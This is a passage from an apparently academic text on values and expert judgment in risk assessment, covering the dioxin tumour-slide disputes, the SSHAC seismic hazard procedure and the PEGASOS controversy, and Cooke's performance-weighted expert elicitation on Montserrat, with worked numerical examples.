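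Jeffrey's proposal still leaves much less room for values. If caution led one pathologist to report 35% for each borderline slide instead of 30%, the expected total would rise by 0.6 of a tumour, whereas the two pathologists' totals differed by 12 when they had to give verdicts. Panels that vote could get some of the same benefit by publishing their votes, because a majority rule treats a slide with four votes out of seven the same as one with all seven.

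### Hedging the claim

Gregor Betz disputed the second premise in a 2013 defence of value-free science. He argued that scientists may be unable to prove a bold hypothesis, but they can weaken it until it is beyond reasonable doubt. In the dioxin case, a scientist could say that the three counts at 10 nanograms ranged from 9 to 27. It would be more useful to say that 10 nanograms a day increased liver tumours in female rats, which is true on every reading.

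Hicks and colleagues object that hedging a claim usually makes it less informative. Few people would dispute that everyday exposure to dioxin causes somewhere between no cancers and a considerable number, but an official could not use that to set a limit. Scientists must decide when to stop hedging, and the decision depends on the harm from saying too little as well as the harm from being wrong. The phrase "reasonable doubt" has the same difficulty, because how much doubt is reasonable depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

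Hedging works best when the weaker claim is still strong enough to decide the matter, as when every figure in Stoto's reasonable range leads to the same choice. The hedged claim about female rats would be enough to ban dioxin under a rule against any chemical that causes cancer in animals. But setting a limit on dioxin in river water requires an estimate of how many cancers a small dose causes, and scientists disagreed about that estimate.

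### Estimating risks instead of testing hypotheses

MacGillivray thinks the first premise also misdescribes risk assessment. Regulators usually want to know how large a chemical's cancer risk is and what each available policy would do about it, not only whether the chemical causes cancer. A significance test does not answer those questions. It also deals only with random error, whereas biased samples and poor measurements are often the larger problem. He wants assessors to make the most accurate estimates they can, show how the results change under different models and inputs, and pass them on to a formal decision analysis with openly stated values.

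He also doubts that assessors can know how bad an error would be. Overestimating the risk of a flood does little harm if the government only improves its emergency plans, but a lot if it moves a town. The assessor may not know which policy officials are considering, and other people may later use the same assessment for a different decision. MacGillivray adds that philosophers tend to count only industry's losses from overregulation, even though money spent on needless protection could also have saved lives elsewhere.

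The borderline slides suggest another reason to keep caution out of the estimates. If the first pathologist reports 22 tumours out of caution, and an official who does not know this adds a safety margin for the same reason, the public bears the burden of that caution twice.

Hicks and colleagues accept that real policies are more complicated than the usual philosophical examples, but reply that complicated effects leave more room for error and that scientists are responsible for the consequences they can foresee. Formal methods also require assessors to choose which models to run, how many, and which data to trust. An assessor who runs ten models without a threshold and one with a threshold has influenced the result before the decision analysis begins. MacGillivray concedes that assessors can rarely describe every uncertainty formally, and that trying takes time and money.

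MacGillivray makes the better case about what assessors should aim for, but his critics are more realistic about what assessors can achieve. An assessor can usually give an estimate that depends less on values than a verdict would, but the remaining choices can still be important. This weakens the claim that comparable assessments leave only a dispute about values. It also complicates the substitution test, because someone who accepts an expert's probability in place of their own may unknowingly accept the expert's caution too, so a dispute that looks factual can be partly about values.

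### Caution and bias

Letting the consequences of errors affect how much evidence one demands is different from reporting whatever suits one's employer or politics. Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, compares an expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. People may get hurt in the rush to leave, but waiting for certainty is also dangerous. Both dangers can reasonably affect how much smoke a person needs to see before shouting, but claiming to see smoke because one wants the building empty would be dishonest. In Douglas's view, values should only help an expert decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, so their influence should fade as the evidence becomes clearer.

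The sponsors' interests only partly match the results of the three dioxin readings. At 10 nanograms, Squire, the reader chosen by the EPA, counted the most tumours, and the 1990 group, which worked for the paper industry, counted the fewest. But Dow also had an interest in finding dioxin safe, and its own scientists counted more than twice as many tumours at that dose as the 1990 group did. At the highest dose, Dow and Squire almost agreed.

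Squire counted tumours generously in both the dosed and the control rats, while the 1990 group counted strictly in both. Someone who wanted dioxin to look dangerous would have counted generously among the dosed rats and strictly among the controls. The counts therefore fit a difference over what qualifies as a tumour better than deliberate slanting, although a sponsor could still have chosen a reader known to be strict or generous. The three readings differed in date and definitions as well as sponsor, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. A better test would be to give the same slides and definitions to many pathologists with different employers, without telling them who was paying.

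Critics have also accused the EPA of leaning towards the conclusion that dioxin is dangerous. The agency's 1994 draft report supported its earlier view that dioxin has no safe threshold. According to Science (2000), the agency's Science Advisory Board praised much of the draft but sent back two key chapters, charging that the agency's scientists had mixed science with policy and left out data that contradicted their conclusions. The reviewers for the National Academies later had the impression that the agency's summary of the human studies emphasised positive findings without fully weighing the negative ones. They still agreed that dioxin probably causes cancer in people.

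Inductive risk does not excuse such omissions. An agency that worries more about missed cancers than about needless regulation can reasonably act on weaker evidence, but it can do so without leaving out contrary studies.

### Managing the value judgments

If assessors cannot avoid every value judgment, an institution can try to manage the rest, most simply through disclosure. When Wikoff, Haws and colleagues (2019) worked on ranges for dioxin in *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools in developing ranges of plausible toxicity values*, they disclosed that Dow had funded them and that one of them worked there. Readers then have reason to look carefully, but they cannot tell from the disclosure whether the ranges are too high or too low, or by how much. A pathologist's disclosure of the rule for borderline slides, and the number of them, would be more useful.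 An official who knows that 12 of the 22 reported tumours were borderline can recalculate the total under a different rule.

Another proposal is for scientists to use values that the public has chosen. MacGillivray asks what authority scientists have to decide which social consequences are worse. Hicks and colleagues answer that the values could come from elected officials, public deliberation or the law that created an agency. The agency's pathologists could then all treat borderline slides the same way, much as default assumptions make assessors fill other gaps consistently.

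However, a law requiring an agency to protect health does not specify whether a missed tumour is twice or ten times as bad as a false alarm. Public deliberation could be more specific, but MacGillivray notes that it has mostly dealt with how to frame a problem and seldom with how to interpret the evidence. Hicks and colleagues agree that this needs more work. They compare it to research on human subjects, where institutions found informed consent difficult to obtain but created training, guidelines and review boards instead of abandoning the principle. A more basic drawback is that an assessment built on the majority's values is of little use to people who reject those values, unless they can see what the result would be under their own.

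Assessors can meet that objection by reporting results under several sets of assumptions. The table below does this for the three dioxin readings, using a rough calculation rather than the EPA's method. The calculation assumes that people respond as female rats do and that everyone takes in one picogram of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day. That intake is a ten-thousandth of the middle dose in the rat study and is at the low end of the EPA's range for ordinary exposure to dioxin and similar compounds. The first column of results is based on a straight line from the controls to the 10-nanogram group, and the second is based on an assumed threshold above ordinary exposure.

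| Reading of the slides | Extra people with liver tumours per million, no threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1978 | 30 | 0 |
| Squire, 1980 | 35 | 0 |
| Seven pathologists, 1990 | 16 | 0 |

US agencies generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable. The estimates are all well above that level if they assume no threshold and below it if they assume one. An official deciding only whether ordinary exposure was acceptable therefore had to settle the threshold question but not the dispute over the slides. The dispute did matter for setting a limit without assuming a threshold, because a limit based on the 1990 reading would allow about 2.3 times as much dioxin as one based on Squire's. Maine relaxed its water-quality standards after the 1990 reading.

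With this approach, ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 sets of results, so someone has to decide which ones to show. An impartial board could let each party to the dispute name assumptions to include, and reject only those without scientific support. The board would still face inductive risk when it decided how much support was enough. But wrongly including an assumption would only add a row to a table, which would do less harm than leaving one out and possibly hiding the result that mattered most to one of the parties.

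## Earthquake hazard panels and the test of a defensible assessment

In 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published separate estimates of how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average results differed widely for most of the plants. Livermore did its study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, and electricity companies fund EPRI. The regulator and the industry then jointly paid for a committee to work out how such studies should use experts, including how to decide which scientific views belong in an assessment.

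### Two estimates for the same plants

Livermore covered all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains, and EPRI covered most of them. Both used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a chosen level. Analysts add up the contributions of all the sources of earthquakes in the area:

yearly rate of strong shaking = ν₁ × q₁ + ν₂ × q₂ + …

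Here ν is the number of earthquakes a source produces per year, and q is the fraction of them that shake the site harder than the chosen level. Suppose a nearby source produces one earthquake every 1,000 years, and 30% of its earthquakes exceed that level at the site. A more distant source produces one every 50 years, and 1% of those exceed it. The total rate is 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years.

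In coastal California, frequent earthquakes give scientists some basis for these numbers. Large earthquakes are too rare in the eastern United States for scientists to understand their causes well, so Livermore and EPRI both relied on experts. Livermore questioned its experts one by one and combined their answers. EPRI grouped its experts on earthquake sources into teams, and its own analysts supplied a weighted set of models for the shaking.

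*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most eastern sites, but their medians were much closer. A single extreme opinion can have this effect. If five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 in 100,000, the median is 3 and the mean is 22. Without the fifth expert, both are 2.5. Two studies that differed only in whether they included that expert would have similar medians and very different means.

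In a past study, one such expert was certain that a whole region of the United States would have earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the scale that describes an earthquake's effects.

### How far procedure was to blame

Budnitz and his six co-authors made up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up in early 1993. Some of those involved wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee instead chose to recommend a better method for future use, and it did not search the old studies for errors.

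The committee described its most important conclusion as being that such differences come from procedure rather than technical matters. The evidence in its report is weaker than that conclusion. The report says that no completely satisfactory explanation for the gap had emerged, and lists differences in inputs as well as procedures among the key reasons. It gives no figure for how much of the gap was procedural. The committee's shorter account, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), says only that the differences are "commonly" due to process.

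It found real procedural faults in earlier studies. Experts had too little face-to-face contact, and some did not know whether they were supposed to defend their own theory or judge everyone's. Sponsors had often committed in advance to weighting all the experts equally. Responsibility for the combined result was spread so widely that nobody clearly had to defend it. Some experts complained that the method of combining their answers was a "black box".

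### Four levels of study

SSHAC wrote guidance and left the assessments to others, as the Red Book committee had wanted a methods board to do for chemicals. It let sponsors choose among four levels of study based on how complex and disputed a question is, how much it affects the result, and how much money is available.

| Level | Sources of evidence | Who weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published research | A technical integrator |
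| 2 | The same, plus conversations with researchers who hold rival views or know the site | A technical integrator |
| 3 | The same, plus meetings where those researchers debate one another | A technical integrator |
| 4 | The same, plus a panel's own discussions | Each member of an expert panel, whose judgments a facilitator then integrates |

A technical integrator is a person or small team who forms a judgment about the state of the science and takes responsibility for it. In one of the committee's examples, engineers want to know whether a bridge in Illinois is safe, and a geologist believes from prehistoric traces that large earthquakes strike the area every 250 to 500 years. At level 2, the integrator asks how the geologist dated the traces and why the geologist thinks those earthquakes must have been large. At level 3, the geologist has to answer colleagues who disagree. The sponsor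 could pay for level 3 on this question and settle for level 1 on the rest.

Level 4 is for the hardest questions. The committee thought some projects were important enough to justify spending a million dollars or more on the hazard analysis and the science behind it.

### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The 1997 procedure gives experts distinct roles. A proponent argues for one hypothesis. An evaluator weighs all the credible hypotheses, including any they favour. An integrator combines the evaluations. A resource expert is someone who knows a particular set of data, such as a geologist who has mapped the nearby faults. The same person can change roles during a study, but everyone has to know which role that person has at the time.

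A science court would also have had proponents, with judges from neighbouring fields ruling on their claims. SSHAC's evaluators declare no winner, and they come from the field itself. They therefore have more expertise than those judges, but this makes one objection to the science court more serious: anyone competent to judge probably has firm views already. The committee's answer was to recruit people who agree to stop acting as advocates. In a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers could remove an expert who supported one model to the exclusion of all others.

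A level 4 study has seven steps:

1. The organisers choose the technical questions that matter most to the result.
2. They choose the experts, using written criteria for selecting and removing them.
3. The experts meet to refine the questions, and everyone receives the same data.
4. Specialists in elicitation train the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and warn them about overconfidence.
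5. Proponents defend their models in workshops, and the facilitator interviews each expert separately.
6. The experts see one another's answers and what these imply for the hazard. They challenge one another and may revise their answers, and the facilitator combines the results.
7. The team documents the reasoning as well as the numbers.

Each expert first gives their own estimate, with its uncertainty, and then guesses what the whole scientific community would conclude if it had the same data and had heard the same discussions.

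The committee tested parts of this in workshops on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. But when the organisers asked them to spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. Asking them to choose one model had made their disagreement look larger than it was.

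For this reason the committee asked experts to agree that a particular probability distribution fairly represented the community's views, including its disagreements, rather than to agree on the science itself. Two seismologists who will never accept each other's models can still agree that both deserve some weight.

### Reviewing the process as well as the science

SSHAC wanted independent experts to review both a study's technical content and its process. The technical review covers the data, models and calculations. The process review covers how the team used its experts, for example whether it heard the full range of views and whether a forceful personality pushed the panel into agreement. Someone who reads only the final report could easily miss a fault in the process.

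Budnitz and colleagues therefore recommended that process reviewers follow the study from the start, while there is still time to correct mistakes. They called waiting until the end a gamble. However, they acknowledged that reviewers who attend every workshop may lose some of their independence.

### How three models become one distribution

Suppose a panel has to estimate the largest earthquake that a source can produce, and three experts each propose a model. The first relies on the historical record and gives magnitude 6, the second relies on the length of the known faults and gives 6.5, and the third relies on similar regions elsewhere and gives 7. Three evaluators hear the arguments, and each divides 100% of the weight among the models.

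| | Magnitude 6 | Magnitude 6.5 | Magnitude 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second evaluator | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Third evaluator | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 30% |

All three magnitudes then go into the hazard calculation with the weights in the bottom row. If they imply yearly chances of damaging shaking of 1, 2 and 6 in 100,000, the mean is 2.9 and the median is 2. Readers of the result can still see a 30% chance that the right figure is 6.

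These numbers depend on keeping the roles separate. If the third evaluator acted as a proponent and gave magnitude 7 a weight of 100%, its combined weight would rise from 30% to 47%, and the mean would rise from 2.9 to 3.6.

A plain average makes sense only if the evaluators are equally credible, draw on the same evidence to the same degree, and together represent the wider field. The workshops are meant to create those conditions, and the facilitator can use unequal weights when they fail. (The procedure has no formula for giving more weight to experts with better records, as some volcano panels do.)

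The distribution does not determine what to do about the plant. If a rule required the yearly chance to be below 2.5 in 100,000, the plant would pass on the median and fail on the mean. The committee let each study's sponsor decide which to emphasise. That choice is partly about how cautious to be, as was the Office of Management and Budget's request that agencies give "central" estimates.

### From the community's views to defensible ones

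The committee judged an assessment by whether it captured "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold. The center is the best estimate, the body contains most of the weight, and the range includes less likely but still credible values.

"Informed" refers to what scientists would think if they all had the panel's data and discussions. Most of them never will, so nobody can find out by asking them. But the committee also called the integrator a "pollster" and the panel a sample of the community, which makes the task sound like an opinion survey.

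The survey idea did help with extreme opinions. The expert who was certain of intensity XII was one of five panelists, but might be the only one in a hundred specialists to hold that view. In that case, the facilitator could give the view a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, which would cut the mean in the earlier example from 22 to about 3.5 in 100,000.

Counting how many experts agree is a poor way to judge a scientific claim, though, because a lone expert with new data may be right. SSHAC partly guarded against this by defining an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' *and* who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning.

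A less obvious problem is that the correction mostly applies to high estimates. The committee saw no reason to reduce an expert's weight when doing so would hardly change the result, and it noted that unusually low estimates hardly affect the mean. If the fifth expert had said 0.01 in 100,000 instead of 100, the mean would have been 2.0 rather than 2.5, and nobody would have objected. In practice, an alarming outlier has to meet a higher standard of evidence than a reassuring one, which, by the argument from inductive risk, is a choice about which error is worse.

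In 2012 the NRC published new guidance, NUREG-2117, based on 15 years of experience with the procedure. It changed the aim to capturing the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", and a later update, NUREG-2213, kept that wording. Evaluators first consider the data, models and methods the wider community has proposed, then build a distribution from the interpretations they can defend technically. The new wording makes it harder to mistake the task for a poll. Evaluators should give a popular model less weight if new data contradict it, and a well-supported model more weight even if only one person has proposed it.

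Part of this was clarification, since the 1997 report had already used the term "technically supportable" for interpretations. But the standard did move from what informed peers would accept towards what the evidence supports. This is better science, but it is harder for an outsider to check. A survey could show roughly how many seismologists favour a model, whereas the evaluators and integrators have to judge for themselves whether a model is defensible, with reviewers scrutinising their work.

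### PEGASOS

Between 2000 and 2004, Swiss nuclear utilities sponsored PEGASOS, a level 4 study of the earthquake hazard at the country's four nuclear plant sites. It was one of the largest seismic hazard studies ever done. Separate panels worked on the sources of earthquakes, the strength of the shaking and the effect of the ground beneath each plant. *Preparing a seismic hazard model for Switzerland* (Musson, Sellami and Brustle, 2009) reports that the overall hazard model combined four smaller ones, each by a team of three experts. Kevin Coppersmith, who had been a member of SSHAC, co-wrote the final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004).

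Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, thought the results were much too high. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005), he reported that they had failed all of his benchmark tests. He argued that in regions with few earthquakes the procedure can greatly overestimate the hazard, because nothing limits how much uncertainty the experts add.

Adding uncertainty can raise the mean without any new evidence of danger. Suppose the best estimate of the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and experts decide that the true figure is equally likely to be that, a third of that, or three times that. The median does not change, but the mean rises to 1.4 in 100,000. If they widen the factor from three to ten, the mean rises to 3.7 in 100,000.

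This is not an error if the experts know that little, because the higher figures are real possibilities. The dispute is about how much of the uncertainty is genuine. Klügel wanted to include only as much uncertainty as the region's data could support. But a region with few earthquakes provides little data, so his rule could make the hazard look low only because scientists know little about it.

Klügel made a better argument about caution in a lecture, *Consistent Reliability between Siting and Design* (2005). He estimated that engineers already design nuclear plants with safety margins 3 to more than 10 times those of ordinary buildings, so he wanted hazard analysts to be realistic and leave the margins to the engineers. If both added caution, it would be counted twice, as with the borderline tumour slides.

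The lecture also describes his tests. In one, the analyst takes a simple hazard model of the quiet site and gives it the earthquake activity of southern California, including the San Andreas fault. A study fails if it predicts stronger shaking for the real site than this model does. In another, the analyst counts every recorded local earthquake twice and makes the same comparison. In a third, the analyst checks whether the historical record contains shaking as strong as the study predicts will occur once in 1,000 years.

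Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that these tests validate nothing. They argued that the tests are just separate hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, so a different answer has no particular significance. They also objected that Klügel had attacked the study before other scientists could read it.

Their reply is convincing about the California test, which depends on the simple model being right. The historical test comes closer to an independent check but is not decisive. Switzerland's earthquake record goes back about 2,200 years, and shaking that happens once in 1,000 years on average has an 11% chance of not happening at a given site in that time. Early records are also likely to be patchy. Both sides had a stake in the result. A high estimate could be expensive for Klügel's employer, and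 his opponents included people who wrote the PEGASOS report and people who served on its panels.

Wang (2005) shared Klügel's doubts in a comment on his paper, but blamed the hazard method, which SSHAC's procedural advice had not addressed. A hazard curve combines many possible earthquakes, so no point on it corresponds to a single earthquake. Wang concluded that nobody should compare such results with historical observations, which would also rule out Klügel's third test. He suspected that technical problems of this kind were a main reason why hazard studies differ. If so, better workshops alone would not make the studies agree. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a review of SSHAC's report, praises the report's "substantial contributions" but also notes that it mainly covers how to elicit and combine opinions, not how to calculate the hazard from them.

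The utilities then sponsored a follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project. Klügel (2016) recalls in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* that the experts worked independently of the sponsors in both projects, and that the Swiss regulator reviewed the work as it went along. The regulator, ENSI (2016), still found the second project's model of earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable", and therefore rejected the project's hazard results too. It considered the models of shaking and of local ground conditions suitable for further use. The ongoing review was mainly meant to prevent a rejection at the end, but it did not. The decision does not prove Klügel right, because a deficient source model can underestimate the hazard as well as overestimate it.

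### Using the procedure elsewhere

Budnitz and colleagues thought their approach would work equally well for volcanoes, floods, nuclear accidents and climate change, and an early study applied it to volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain. The steps that remove accidental differences between experts transfer most easily. Experts on any subject can start from the same data, answer the same precisely worded question and find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the wording.

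There is less evidence that separate teams would then reach similar results. SSHAC said its guidance would succeed if independent groups got "comparable" results, meaning that they overlap within their uncertainty. Its workshops did not test this. The test is also easy to pass when the uncertainty is large, because two very wide distributions will overlap even if their means, which may decide the policy, are far apart.

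A distribution would appeal to Stoto's board mainly because it contains more information than a range of reasonable estimates. Ana and Ben disagree only about the probability of an accident. A range could not settle their dispute, but the mean from a panel that weighted their views equally would justify the precaution. Ben would then have lost a dispute about facts while still believing his lower figure, and the dispute would end only if he agreed to use the panel's figure instead. The Swiss utilities had chosen the procedure and paid for the study, yet an analyst at one of their plants would not accept the result.

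## Volcano forecasts and weighting experts by their record

The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. It calculates these weights, whereas SSHAC's integrator decides how much weight each view deserves. The model's longest trial was on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls it a key decision-support procedure during an eruption crisis there from 1995 to 2018.

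### What officials on Montserrat needed to know

The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 after 400 years of quiet, on an island of about 12,000 people. The greatest danger was from pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash. Aspinall (2006) explains in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that volcanologists already had a reason to want a formal way of giving advice. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated people for several months because of an eruption that never developed, and the scientists quarrelled in public.

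In March 1997 the organisers questioned five scientists in Britain and ten on the island. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes the method as experimental and the results as only part of the advice to the authorities. On average, the experts expected the eruption to last another 2.4 years, but their range went up to about 50 years. The volcano erupted on and off until 2010, within the range but much later than the average.

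That June a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice. Officials then could not tell from the scientists' probabilities whether the north of the island was "safe". Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, therefore turned the probabilities into risks of death. Scientists estimated how likely events such as a large explosion were, where each would strike, and what share of the people there it would harm. A computer then simulated 10,000 six-month periods.

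| Where people live | Chance of at least 1 death in six months | Chance of at least 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |

Emptying the exclusion zone would have cut the chance of a death by a factor of about 25, but the chance of a disaster with ten or more deaths by a factor of only about four. An official who especially feared a disaster therefore had more reason to move everyone north.

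The estimates could not show how much risk was acceptable. A resident of Salem, a town near the volcano, had about a 1 in 450 chance of dying in a year. Baxter and colleagues rated this "moderate" on a scale from England's chief medical officer, a level of risk that most people might find only marginally tolerable. Interviews with survivors of the June 1997 flow suggested that they had taken a greater risk for some personal benefit. By the substitution test, giving such people the scientists' probabilities might not have kept them out of the area.

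From 2003 a committee appointed by the British government updated the assessments, usually every six months, using the same method so that officials could compare the results over time. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that Montserrat never set a tolerable level of volcanic risk. Aspinall and Wadge could link few, if any, zone boundary changes to specific advice from the committee, although most changes were consistent with its estimates. When they wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

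### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Experts answer target questions, which are the ones officials care about, and test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values, and should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

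These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, compare these probabilities with s₁ to s₄, the shares of the N true answers that fall in each interval:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of D at least this large by chance. With enough questions, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so C can be calculated from that distribution. A score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are unlikely to be right.

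An expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this range that an expert's interval i covers, the information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

averaged over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the widths on a logarithmic scale.) An expert's weight is then

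w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions. The software sets the cut-off, α, to maximize this combined distribution's C × I on the test questions. Having a cut-off also ensures that, over many questions, experts can expect the most weight only if they state their true beliefs.

### Two experts and ten test questions

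Suppose Iris and Jack each answer ten test questions.

| | Iris | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration, C | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information, I | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| C × I | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

Iris's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, since 5% of ten answers is half an answer, and an interval can only contain whole answers. For the information scores, suppose that on one question Iris gives the values 10, 30 and 60, and Jack gives 80, 90 and 110. The extended range runs from 0 to 120. Iris's intervals are 10, 20, 30 and 60 units wide, which gives an information score of 0.57. Jack's are 80, 10, 20 and 10 units wide, which gives 1.05. For simplicity, the other nine questions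 give the same information scores.

The target question is how far the next large pyroclastic flow will travel. The distance to a village is Iris's 95% value and Jack's 50% value, so Iris gives the flow a 5% chance of passing the village and Jack gives it 50%. The weighted average of their probabilities is 13%, and the ordinary average is 27.5%. An official who would evacuate the village at anything above 20% would therefore evacuate if the analyst used the ordinary average, but not if the analyst used the weighted one.

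If the cut-off were above 0.10, Jack would have no weight and the answer would be Iris's 5%. One expert likewise received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed.

Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. Four true answers fell outside Jack's ranges. If six had, three at each end, his calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and his share of the weight to about 0.4%. An expert whose ranges contain every true answer can still score badly. If all ten answers were below the expert's middle values, the calibration score would be about 0.001.

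On Montserrat, more than 70 scientists and technical staff took a test that the organisers had written hastily in the first weeks of the crisis. One question asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide. The group included local technicians, and Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would probably have disregarded their views. The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest.

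Analysts can narrow such gaps by calculating the scores as if there had been fewer questions. Counting a third as many reduced the ratio on Montserrat to 27, and Aspinall reports that the people involved in a study often find such weights easier to accept. It seems reasonable not to let someone lose almost all their weight because of a short, hurried test. But if an analyst counted Iris and Jack's ten questions as five, Jack's share would rise to 43% and the chance of the flow passing the village to 24%, enough for the official to evacuate. The theory includes no rule for how much to reduce the count, so the analyst has to choose.

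### An impartial rule instead of impartial experts

Goossens and Cooke argue in *Expert judgement* that officials cannot settle a dispute by finding impartial experts. Experts have interests, including "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations", and they would disagree even without them because the science is uncertain. Giving every viewpoint equal weight does not solve the problem either, since the number of experts who hold a view may depend on how much funding their institutes receive.

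Their alternative is for the parties to accept the rule for choosing and combining experts before they see the result. The rule should test experts against known facts, encourage them to be honest and avoid prejudging any of them, and outsiders should be able to reproduce the result. A party that later rejects the result can't just say it dislikes it, but has to explain what was wrong with the rule and why it agreed to it. The parties don't have to believe the result, so Ben could accept a panel's figure for the decision and still hold his own estimate.

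With such a rule, Stoto's board could use experts from both the gas company and its opponents. The board would still have to be impartial, because someone has to write the test questions and choose the settings. Aspinall reports that in a British study of dam safety, the analysts tightened the settings step by step until only six of the eleven experts had any weight. The results were not dramatically different from those of the standard method, but parties who had agreed only to "weighting by performance" would not have been agreeing to that particular choice.

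A recent study for the World Health Organization, co-authored by Cooke, combined this approach with an attempt to find impartial experts. Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, asked experts how much of the illness from each of 40 hazards, such as parasites and heavy metals, reaches people through food, water, soil or other routes. Experts answered 13 test questions for each combination of hazard and region they chose, with some questions shared between combinations. The organisers excluded people who worked in industry and asked the rest to declare conflicts of interest.

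The exclusion is sensible despite Cooke's earlier argument. Test questions can expose an expert who is careless or overconfident about everything, but not one who answers them honestly and slants only the target answers that an employer cares about.

### How well weighting works

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies from after 2006, with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05, so a weighting rule could reduce the influence of many poorly calibrated experts.

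Weights will tend to score well on the questions used to set them. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights with about 80% of each study's test questions, compared the results on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights had a higher C × I than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. This advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, because equal weights were better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights.

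The better method therefore depends partly on what the user needs. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but an official planning for the worst may not, because the narrower range is more likely to miss the actual outcome. Judging both methods on C × I also favours performance weights, which are designed to increase that quantity.

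Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ only by luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If only luck separated the real experts, a panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others, at least within one set of questions.

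Those experts are harder to identify from a short test. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the analysts calculated the experts' weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received none of the weight with some sets and all of it with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

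Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor. Hanea and colleagues also point out that equal weighting often does well against more complicated rules, and that little is known about what makes a good test question. The questions held back in these studies were also test questions, so success on them does not show that the experts were right about the target questions.

The Montserrat forecasts allow a rarer kind of check, a comparison with what the volcano did. Aspinall and Wadge scored 110 of the committee's forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), a method from weather forecasting. A 10% forecast of something that did not happen scores 0.01, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25, which is worse. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for people's lives, 83% beat an uninformed forecast. The committee evidently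 knew something about the volcano, but this does not show that weighting the experts helped, because the forecasts were not compared with an equally weighted average.

### Other ways to combine experts

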